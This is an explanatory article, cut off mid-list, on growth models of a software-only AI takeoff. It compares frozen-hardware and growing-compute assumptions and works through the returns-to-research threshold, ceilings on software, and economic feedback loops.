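# Frozen-hardware and growing-compute scenarios in models of software-only AI takeoff

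## What is a software-only takeoff, and how is it modeled?

A software-only takeoff is a rapid rise in the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving their own software, without needing more or better computer chips. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than computing hardware: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the tools engineers build around a finished model. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers have recently asked the narrower question of how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research and only the software got better.

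Economists and forecasters study this question with small growth models, but they disagree about what to assume for computing power, or "compute." Frozen-hardware scenarios hold the compute available for AI research constant from a stated date, while growing-compute scenarios let it keep rising. Both usually start from the same equation, which is simplest when hardware is frozen.

### What AI companies use compute for

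An AI company divides its compute among training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often at small scale. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or write code for the company's own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as separate inputs because a shortage of each would slow progress at a different point.

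Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a minority of research and development compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6% of that $5 billion. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The remainder overstates spending on experiments because it also covers synthetic data and models the companies never released. Inference has since grown, and OpenAI's compute in 2025 split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

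Much of this inference capacity now serves customers, but if AI could do research, the same chips could run AI researchers instead. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's capacity could supply about 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems do.

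Modelers use a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its engineers find a training method that needs half the computation for the same result. The company can now train a model that would previously have taken 200,000 chips, so its effective compute has doubled. If it also triples its stock of chips, its effective compute is six times what it was originally. A frozen-hardware model holds the number of chips fixed, so effective compute grows only through software improvements like the new training method.

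Software can contribute a lot by itself. By a measure that Cunningham and colleagues report, the compute needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better software also increases how much inference the same chips can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts effective compute in researcher-equivalents. If engineers halve the compute it takes to run one AI researcher, the existing chips can run twice as many.

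### The software loop and the slower loops through hardware

That last step closes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces better software, and better software makes better AI. The loop can speed up or slow down, as Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers yield enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, however, so the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs six, the two researchers take three months, and if the doubling after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half,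 and later doublings come faster still. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

AI could also speed up its own development through hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories and more chips. They separate these from the software loop mainly because the delays differ. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but a company then needs many months to accumulate enough of the new chips to matter, and building new chip factories takes years.

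Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research before chip design and chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have complete records of how their own staff do it. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from person to person and have to test designs in the physical world, while automating chip production would require advanced robots. Eth and Davidson say that the supply of chips would probably not stay fixed in practice, but a frozen-hardware model holds it fixed to isolate what the software feedback loop, the fastest one, could do on its own. Modelers freeze hardware in several ways.

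### Building the standard model

Models of a software-only takeoff usually start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adapts it to AI in three steps. Let S be the level of software, L research labor and C experiment compute.

The first step combines labor and compute into research effort, R:

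R = L^α C^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to experiment compute. At α = 0.5, doubling labor with compute fixed raises research effort by 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. This formula assumes that extra labor can always make up for scarce compute to some degree. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which compute can set a hard limit on research effort.

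Research effort then determines how fast software improves:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is the rate at which software improves, and a is a constant that matches the model to the pace of progress at the start. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up in parallel. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so at λ = 0.6 a doubling of effort raises the pace by about 52%. The exponent β describes how fast new improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the growth rate of software, g:

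g = a R^λ S^(−β)

At β = 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 16% if research effort does not change. Progress with a constant workforce would therefore slow indefinitely.

The last step is to let the workforce grow. Once AI does all the research, labor is proportional to software (L ∝ S), because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labor from the same chips. Forethought counts a capability improvement as a "doubling" if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

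Much depends on this step, and companies have not yet reached the situation it describes. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate unaided. They put the actual increase per point at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

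Tadepalli objects to the proportionality itself because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match one of the field's best researchers, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore models efficiency (how much research a chip delivers on tasks AI can do) separately from capability (the share of tasks AI can do at all), and finds that a software explosion needs fast progress in both. If capability grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If efficiency grows too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which don't account for shortages of experiment compute. The standard model merges the two conditions into one, which makes it easier to solve but probably leads it to overestimate what large numbers of weak AI researchers can do.

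### Why the threshold is r = 1

With hardware frozen, C is a constant. Substituting L ∝ S into the growth equation and gathering all the constants into a single k leaves

g = k S^(λα − β)

Only the sign of the exponent matters for the direction of growth. If λα is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λα is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, software grows at a steady exponential rate. Modelers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to software research:

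r = λα / β

Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles and compute stays fixed, so researchers can estimate it from data. If r is 1.2, doubling all the labor so far yields 1.2 doublings of software, which supply 1.2 doublings of labor for the next round.

Papers define r differently. Chan and colleagues leave experiment compute out of their equation and use r = λ/β, which would give 2.4 instead of 1.2 with the exponents above. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also leaves out experiment compute and uses r for the whole exponent on software, 1 + λ − β. Under all three definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1, but values other than 1 are not comparable across definitions.

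Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and r = 1.2, which imply β = 0.25. Each doubling of software doubles research labor, which raises the growth rate by 23%, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 16%. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by about 3.5% per doubling, so each doubling takes 96.6% as long as the one before (a factor of 2^(β − λα)).

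Converting this into days requires a starting pace. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation speeds this up by a factor of 8 (range 2 to 32), so the first doubling takes about 11.4 days. For this estimate, it defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labor. The equation alone gives a similar speedup, since 900^(λα) is about 7.7. The table compares the median case with two others that differ only in β, ignoring for now any limit on how good software can get.

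| Days needed for | β = 0.40 (r = 0.75) | β = 0.30 (r = 1) | β = 0.25 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Second doubling | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third doubling | 13.1 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth doubling | 14.1 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Fifth doubling | 15.1 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| All of the first ten (about 1,000-fold) | 159 | 114 | 98 |

The three cases stay fairly close together at first. Even where growth fades, software improves a thousandfold in a little over five months, mostly because of the initial speed-up. Without that speed-up, the median case would need more than two years to improve as much. Whether r is above 1 is therefore a poor guide to how fast software would improve in the first few months.

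How much the doubling time changes from one doubling to the next depends on λα as well as r. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort in their worked example, which amounts to setting λα to 1. At r = 0.7, each of their doublings takes 35% longer than the last. With λα at 0.3 and the same r, each doubling takes only 9% longer.

Doubling times of eleven days are also hard to reconcile with training runs that last three months. The equation leaves out this delay by assuming that improved software adds labor immediately. In practice, companies would have to rely on refining existing models or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought ran a variant in which part of the progress goes into faster training runs, and its broad conclusions held.

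### The ceiling on software

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times in the table would keep shrinking, and software would become infinitely good after about eleven months. Ord points out that probably nobody in the field expects this. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to cross a chip, so growth must level off somewhere. The equation may still describe the steep part of the curve well.

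Forethought models the leveling-off by lowering r by the same amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. It places the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. It bases that range on comparisons with how efficiently people learn and, by its own account, a fair amount of guesswork.

r falls from 1.2 to 1 after one-sixth of the doublings between software's starting level and its ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends once software has improved about 50-fold, when each doubling takes around ten days. Progress stays fast for some time afterward. Under these assumptions, the first thousandfold improvement takes about 105 days, only a week longer than with no ceiling.

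## What exactly is held fixed when hardware is frozen?

The calculations above treat compute as a constant, C. But "hardware is fixed" can mean several things, and under some meanings a company's researchers could still gain a lot of compute. A modeler can freeze the world's stock of AI chips, one company's total compute, the part it uses for research, the part it uses for experiments, the size of its largest training run, or the quality of each chip. Models also differ in when the freeze begins and its purpose.

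### Six quantities that a model can freeze

The loosest version freezes the world's stock of AI chips, so a company can get more only if someone else gives them up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison, by the end of 2025. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the compute in operation, so in principle its compute could have grown seven- to tenfold without anyone making another chip. Companies already transfer capacity this way. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google.

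A fixed stock is a much stricter assumption than fixed spending. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies sales equivalent to about 13 million H100s that year. If manufacturers repeated those sales in 2026, the stock would still grow by two-thirds. A forecast in which AI investment levels off therefore remains a growing-compute scenario for some years.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) splits the growth in a company's compute into parts, so we can see what each freeze removes. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional leading AI company goes through a rapid takeoff. The forecast projected that the leading company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year through 2027, because the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. The growth in the stock came from better chips (1.35-fold) and more of them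 (1.65-fold). The table below multiplies the parts that remain under each freeze. It also gives the growth rate of compute, g_C, as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so the parts' contributions can be added rather than multiplied.

| What the model freezes | Yearly growth left in the leading company's compute | g_C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4-fold | 1.22 |
| Chip quality | 2.5-fold | 0.91 |
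| The company's share of the world's stock | 2.25-fold | 0.81 |
| The world's stock | 1.5-fold | 0.41 |
| The company's total compute | None | 0 |

If the world's stock of chips is frozen, a company's compute can still grow at a third of the original rate as the company uses a larger share of that stock. A company that starts with OpenAI's share could keep this up for only about five years, because by then it would be using every chip in the world.

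Constant chip quality is easy to confuse with a constant number of chips. A company can still buy more chips if only quality is fixed, and it can replace old chips with faster ones if only the number is fixed. The gain from replacement may be large. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform six times as many calculations per second as an H100, partly because each Rubin is physically bigger. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for such differences. Even when the number and quality of chips are both constant, better software can get more work out of them. Dean assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the chips' rated speed, which leaves room for up to a 2.5-fold gain without new hardware.

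A company with constant total compute can still move chips from serving customers to research. If it splits its compute about evenly between the two, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could nearly double its research compute by turning customers away, although it would lose the revenue. Dean projects a milder version of this shift as AI takes over research.

Forethought holds research compute constant, which rules out moving more chips into research. This is a strong restriction, because a company has most to gain from moving them when AI can do all the research. In Forethought's model, C stands for experiment compute, but the chips that run the AI researchers must also stay constant, or labor would not be proportional to software. At Forethought's median values, doubling experiment compute alone raises the pace of software progress by 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), while doubling all research compute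 also doubles the number of AI researchers and raises the pace by 52% (2^0.6). Ord, whose equation leaves out experiments, uses C for the compute that supplies AI labor, so holding C constant fixes different chips in his model than in Forethought's.

If a model freezes only experiment compute, the company can add AI researchers but not chips for their experiments. It can still use its existing chips better. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, describes a team that normally gets 20% of a company's chips. Giving the team all of them today would not make it five times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With very fast AI coders, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the company could give all its chips to its most important project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility alone would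 speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The size of the largest training run is also a separate quantity, because it depends on how many chips a company assigns to the run and for how long. A company with a fixed stock of chips can double the size of a three-month run by extending it to six months, or enlarge it by taking chips from experiments. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so the company could have done a run roughly ten times as large if it had stopped all its other research and development computing.

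Kokotajlo and Lifland also limit the total computation in any training run. They estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each new level of AI under this limit and with a fixed supply of hardware. For the step from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research, they give a 25% chance that the missing skills take no more computation to train than the coder did, in which case they expect human researchers to need about two years. They give a 30% chance that the missing skills would take more. Researchers would then have to make training more efficient first, because the company cannot enlarge the training run, and the estimate rises to about five years. Some of that delay would disappear in a model that froze the company's total compute but allowed longer training runs.

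### When the freeze begins

Compute grows until the freeze and then stays constant, so the frozen level depends on when the freeze begins. At Dean's growth rate, a freeze that begins a year later leaves 3.4 times as much compute.

Forethought starts its freeze when a company deploys AI that fully automates AI research. It also assumes that nobody then slows the work down to understand what the AI has found, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. Forethought does not tie its simulations to a particular year, but its median value for r, the returns to software research, depends on one. It lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements that researchers will have used up by 2030. It assumes that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, and expects about three of those by then. The same rule implies that a freeze in 2036 would begin with r near 0.7, so growth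 would slow from the outset. But the company would have far more chips by that time, an advantage that r does not capture.

Kokotajlo and Lifland start their freeze at the "superhuman coder," which they assume arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as a company's best programmer but 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. People still decide which experiments to run, so the freeze covers a period of partly human research that Forethought's main model leaves out. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast this period lasts about four months, but they think there is a 10% chance that it lasts nearly a year or longer.

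The two starting points are closer than they sound. Forethought's AI replaces every researcher, including the mediocre ones, with 30 fast copies of equal ability. Forethought judges it closer to the superhuman coder than to the "superhuman AI researcher" that comes next in AI 2027. The starting points differ mostly in what humans can do in each model.

AI 2027 does not apply its hardware freeze consistently. In the scenario, the company goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Dean's forecast has the company's compute growing by a factor of about 2.5 over that period, at the yearly rate given above. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this forecast to work out how many AI researchers the company could run. They hold hardware fixed when calculating how fast software improves, but in the scenario itself the company keeps getting new chips.

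A modeler can also leave the date open. In the simplest theoretical models, an AI that can fully replace human researchers appears at some unspecified moment, and every input except the quality of the algorithms stays constant afterward. This is enough to work out the conditions under which progress would accelerate, but not the starting pace, because the model doesn't specify how much compute the company has when the process begins.

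### Growth until automation, then a freeze

Forethought's main simulations begin at full automation, with the whole initial speed-up arriving at once. Its "gradual boost" variant begins earlier, while compute is still growing. At first, AI adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress. Over five years, this speed-up rises linearly to its full value, which is eightfold in the median case, while compute doubles 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase. Both compute and the speed-up from automation then stay fixed for the rest of the simulation.

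Twelve doublings in five years amount to 5.3-fold growth a year, well above Dean's 3.4-fold and also above the roughly fourfold growth that OpenAI achieved in 2025. But in the model, this compute determines only how much AI speeds up research at each point. It does not separately allow more experiments or larger training runs, so its main effect is on when full automation arrives.

The variant also makes full automation coincide with the end of compute growth. Forethought picked five years because it thought compute could keep growing rapidly for about that long. That is reasonable, but full automation could easily take less time or more. If it took two years, compute would still be growing during the first three years of the takeoff. If it took ten, the company would spend five years with constant compute and human researchers still doing part of the work.

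Takeoffs were more dramatic in this variant. The chance that software alone would fit ten years of AI progress into one rose from 17% to 32%, where a year of progress means the combined gains from software and compute at recent rates. Forethought attributes the difference to two changes other than the growth in compute. It raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7, because the simulation starts before researchers have used up the easier improvements, and it moved the ceiling on software three orders of magnitude further away.

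Forethought arrived at the 1.7 by cutting an earlier estimate of 3, reasoning that researchers with fixed hardware cannot look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. That reduction makes sense after the freeze, but the variant applies it from the beginning, while compute is still growing 4,096-fold. The variant therefore probably understates how fast software would improve before full automation, and is not much help in estimating how growing compute affects a takeoff.

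### Why modelers freeze hardware

Cunningham and colleagues hold hardware constant as part of a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI being sufficient to accelerate progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs (human labor, training compute, etc.)". Exogenous inputs come from outside the system. If chips and software both improved during a simulation, it would be hard to tell whether AI had accelerated its own development or the extra chips had done it.

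The test gives a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't predict how fast software will improve. The earlier example with r at 0.75 fails the test, yet its software improves a thousandfold in about five months. A model that passes may accelerate too gradually for anyone to notice for years.

The word "exogenous" also leaves room for some hardware growth. If a company spends its AI revenue on chips, those chips come from inside the system. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their fullest model. Software feedback alone can then be too weak to sustain acceleration, even if the whole system, including the economic feedback loop, is strong enough. Failing the test with frozen hardware therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion at that point, but not an acceleration in which AI revenue funds more chips.

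Forethought freezes hardware to get a low estimate. It calls the absence of compute growth "obviously a conservative assumption" and says compute will probably keep rising, which would add to progress. Using its results as a central forecast of total AI progress therefore leaves out the contribution from compute growth.

It would be equally wrong to treat the results as a lower bound, because only the compute assumption is cautious. Forethought assumes no human delays, and it warns that its main simulations overstate the takeoff, since weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation. Nobody has shown that the cautious assumption makes up for the generous ones. Research compute could also fall, because a company that needs money may move chips from research back to serving customers.

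Ord holds compute constant as an approximation, assuming that compute grows "much slower" than software efficiency once software gains speed up further gains. This is reasonable in fast takeoffs. With Forethought's median values and no ceiling, software improves about a thousandfold in 98 days, while compute growing at Dean's rate would increase by only 39%. But if full automation only doubled the pace of software progress instead of raising it eightfold, the same improvement would take about 13 months, and compute would nearly quadruple in that time.

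The approximation is accurate only if software grows much faster than compute, so a modeler who uses it to find out whether software will grow quickly has assumed part of the answer. This isn't a problem in Ord's paper, which is about the most explosive possibilities, but it is in simulations where progress slows down, because the growth in compute that the approximation leaves out matters more when software grows slowly.

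Kokotajlo and Lifland's original forecast holds hardware fixed at its March 2027 level. They list growth in training and experiment compute among the things they had no time to model, and they published a revised model in December 2025. In the original, the median time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, short enough to make fixed hardware a defensible approximation. But the upper end of their 80% interval lies beyond 2100, so in at least a tenth of the simulations the company works for more than 70 years with the same hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their slowest estimates for the final step are probably too high, though they find it conceivable that software progress would nearly stall without more training compute. The slow simulations may indicate how far software can go on 2027 hardware. They are not evidence of a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence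 will take until the next century, because hardware will not stay fixed for that long.

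## Does growing compute make an explosion more likely, or only faster?

Frozen-hardware models leave out growth in the stock of chips, which has been roughly tripling every year. Even if software could take off on a fixed stock, it doesn't follow that a takeoff is more likely with a growing one, though people often draw that conclusion. New chips would speed up AI progress, but a software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. Compute that grows at a steady rate can produce such acceleration only for a while, but compute growth that itself depends on AI could do more.

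### Why steady growth adds only a constant

Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software and physical compute:

g_E = g_S + g_C

If a company triples its chips every year, g_C stays constant at 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). Adding this constant to g_S makes effective compute grow faster, but that growth rate rises over time only if g_S does. If software is already accelerating, effective compute accelerates with or without new chips. If software grows exponentially at a steady rate, effective compute does too, and new chips only make that steady rate higher. On this argument, an explosion is equally likely with frozen hardware and with growing compute, and compute would change the odds only if its own growth rate kept rising.

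The sum is correct, but the argument treats g_S as independent of compute. In the standard model, g_S depends on compute because a company can use new chips to run more experiments and more AI researchers. To find out whether this could make software progress accelerate, we have to let C grow in the equation for software.

### The growth equation when compute rises

Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labor depends on both the software and the chips that run it, so L ∝ SC. If a company splits its growing compute between experiments and AI researchers in constant proportions, research effort L^α C^(1−α) is proportional to S^α C, and the growth rate of software becomes

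g_S = k S^(λα − β) C^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of g_S itself:

(1/g_S) dg_S/dt = (λα − β) g_S + λ g_C

The left side is positive when software progress is accelerating and negative when it is slowing down. The first term on the right is the effect of the software feedback loop minus the slowdown from improvements getting harder to find. The second term is the contribution from new chips. Freezing hardware sets g_C to zero, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the sign of λα − β, as before. The size of the second term depends on how the company uses its new chips. If it used them only for experiments, the term would be λ(1 − α) g_C, which is half as large at α = 0.5.

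If r is above 1, both terms are positive, so software progress accelerates whether or not compute grows. Growing compute only makes the explosion happen sooner. With Forethought's median values and no ceiling, software becomes infinitely good about eleven months after automation if hardware is frozen, and about eight and a half months after if compute triples every year.

If r is below 1, the first term is negative, and it gets larger in size as g_S rises. On frozen hardware nothing offsets it, so growth fades out. With growing compute, the two terms cancel when

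g_S = λ g_C / (β − λα)

Software growth rises when it is below this rate and falls when it is above it, so it settles there. For example, if λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, then r is 0.6 and the settled growth rate of software is three times that of compute. If compute triples every year, software then improves 27-fold (3 cubed) every year, with no explosion. Before automation, the same values give software growth of about 3.7-fold a year, assuming that the company's human research staff also tripled every year.

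The table repeats this calculation for other values of β, keeping λ and α the same and ignoring any ceiling on software.

| r | β | Yearly software growth before automation | Long run after automation, hardware frozen | Long run after automation, compute tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 2.4-fold | Fades out | 4.3-fold a year |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 3.7-fold | Fades out | 27-fold a year |
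| 0.75 | 0.40 | 5.2-fold | Fades out | 729-fold a year |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 7.2-fold | Fades out | About 390-million-fold a year |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 14-fold | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

For r below 1, full automation multiplies the long-run growth rate of software by 1/(1 − r) if staff and compute were growing equally fast beforehand. The multiplier is 2.5 at r = 0.6 and 10 at r = 0.9. Growing compute leaves the threshold for an explosion at r = 1, but it allows much faster long-run progress when r is just below that threshold.

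Software would hit its ceiling before growth reached the rate of 390 million, so that figure is not a forecast. Forethought estimates that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r stays at 0.9 and automation causes no immediate jump in the pace of research, software would improve by that much in about three to five years with compute tripling every year, and in 9 to 37 years on frozen hardware. For many practical purposes, a company with growing compute and an r of 0.9 is in much the same position as one whose r is slightly above 1.

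These settled rates are probably too high, because they assume that λ stays at 0.6 however many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this kind of extrapolation implausible. Extra researchers help only if a project can be split into separate useful tasks whose results fit back together, and past experience comes from far smaller workforces than an explosion in their number would produce. If λ falls as the workforce grows, better software and new chips both add less to research, since λ appears in both terms of the equation.

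The equation also assumes that better software is equally useful at every scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which an algorithm helps only if the company has enough training compute to use it. If T is training compute, capability equals the smaller of S and T, multiplied by T. On frozen hardware, capability stalls at T² no matter how good the algorithms become. If T triples every year and S stays above T, capability grows ninefold a year, which is rapid but steady growth, not an explosion.

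Real algorithms lie somewhere between this extreme and the standard model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that scale dependence makes a software explosion less likely, but probably not by much. His conclusion rests on a guess that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would mean that little of the measured progress comes from moving to larger scales.

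### Acceleration that does not last

Steadily growing compute can make software accelerate, with each doubling shorter than the last, until growth settles at a constant rate. In the earlier case with r at 0.6, if AI takes over research without an immediate jump in its pace, software at first doubles every 6.3 months. It doubles every 3.5 months after two years and every 2.7 months after five, close to the settled value of 2.5 months.

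If the supply of new chips stopped, this acceleration would end at once and growth would start to fade. Shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence that r is above 1 and an intelligence explosion has begun while a company's compute is still growing. Doubling times could also lengthen. If automation immediately made research eight times as fast, software growth would start well above its settled rate and slow toward it.

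New chips can also prolong an acceleration that software began by itself. In Forethought's model with a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration on frozen hardware ends when r has fallen to 1, after software has improved about 50-fold. If compute triples every year and the decline in r comes from a rising β, acceleration continues until r is about 0.93 and software has improved about 200-fold. This adds only two doublings because the software loop is so fast by then that tripling compute each year adds little.

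The answer also depends on how an explosion is defined. If progress must keep accelerating until software nears its ceiling, the answer depends almost entirely on r. If progress only has to exceed a certain speed, compute growth contributes directly to reaching it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 forecasting study that used a speed threshold. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked participants to estimate the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

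If compute triples every year, and λ and α are as above, effective compute would eventually grow three times as fast as before automation if r were above about 0.77. On frozen hardware, growth could stay that fast indefinitely only if r were at least 1. So if r is between those two values, a lasting speed-up of this size happens only if compute keeps growing.

### When AI pays for its own chips

So far, g_C has been a number the modeler chooses. But AI companies buy chips with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. If better AI brings in more money, companies can buy more chips, which improve the AI further. When this economic feedback loop is strong enough, g_C rises over time, and the argument that steady growth adds only a constant no longer applies.

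Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how strong feedback loops must be to make growth explosive in an economy with several kinds of research. In their model, which belongs to the same family as the Jones model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

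They calculate this from three kinds of data: the share of income that goes to labor, how quickly research gets harder in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to reach the threshold. Automating 8% would already double long-run economic growth. Further automation raises growth more steeply near the threshold, just as long-run growth in the table above rises sharply as r approaches 1.

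Hardware research is a large part of the reason. Returns to research have historically diminished much more slowly in chips than in other sectors, so automating a task in hardware research brings the economy about ten times closer to explosive growth than automating a task in ordinary production. A model that freezes hardware excludes this feedback loop. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (infinite output) within six years.

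The low thresholds depend on the generous assumption that AI work can always substitute to some degree for work that only people can do. If it can't, the remaining human tasks limit output, and each additional AI worker contributes less. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but the 13% and six-year figures leave out bottlenecks. They also caution that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the steep part of the growth curve.

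Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to AI progress, and their model can describe either a whole economy or a single company. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts. It takes a simple form if we leave out data, assume that an AI's capability is proportional to software times training compute, and assume that research labor is proportional to capability times inference compute. Let y be the percentage by which a company's income rises when its AI becomes 1% more capable. Progress then accelerates if

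r + y + yλ/β > 1

The first part, r, is the software loop. The second is a loop that bypasses software research: capability raises income, income buys training compute, and training compute raises capability. In the third, income buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers, who then improve the software. If y is zero, only the frozen-hardware condition remains. The formula assumes that a company with 1% more income adds 1% more new compute than it otherwise would.

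A hypothetical company has y = 0.2 and the same other values as before, λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5.

| Feedback loop | Part of the condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better software supplies more research labor | r | 0.60 |
| Income buys training compute | y | 0.20 |
| Income buys compute for research | yλ/β | 0.24 |
| All three together | r + y + yλ/β | 1.04 |

No single loop or pair of loops would be enough, but together they just exceed 1, so this company's progress accelerates. If its compute tripled every year regardless of how good its AI was, software growth would settle at 27-fold a year, and it would fade out if the hardware were frozen. So growing compute can make an explosion possible when r is below 1, provided that AI itself causes enough of the growth in compute.

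In this example y has to be above 0.18, and nobody has a good estimate of its real value. It looks small for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

For AI companies, y is probably higher. Their revenue and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If better AI caused all the revenue growth, y would be near 0.4, but the true value is lower because revenue also grows as customers discover what existing models can do. However, investors, not customers, finance most of these companies' spending, and their willingness to pay could respond to new capabilities more strongly than revenue does, or collapse if progress is disappointing.

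### How strong is the software loop now?

The software loop is the only one of the three whose strength Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate. Their calculation holds compute fixed, although it uses data from years in which compute was growing. The strength of the loop is the product of three factors:

- The return to research is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each tripled every year, which makes this factor 1.
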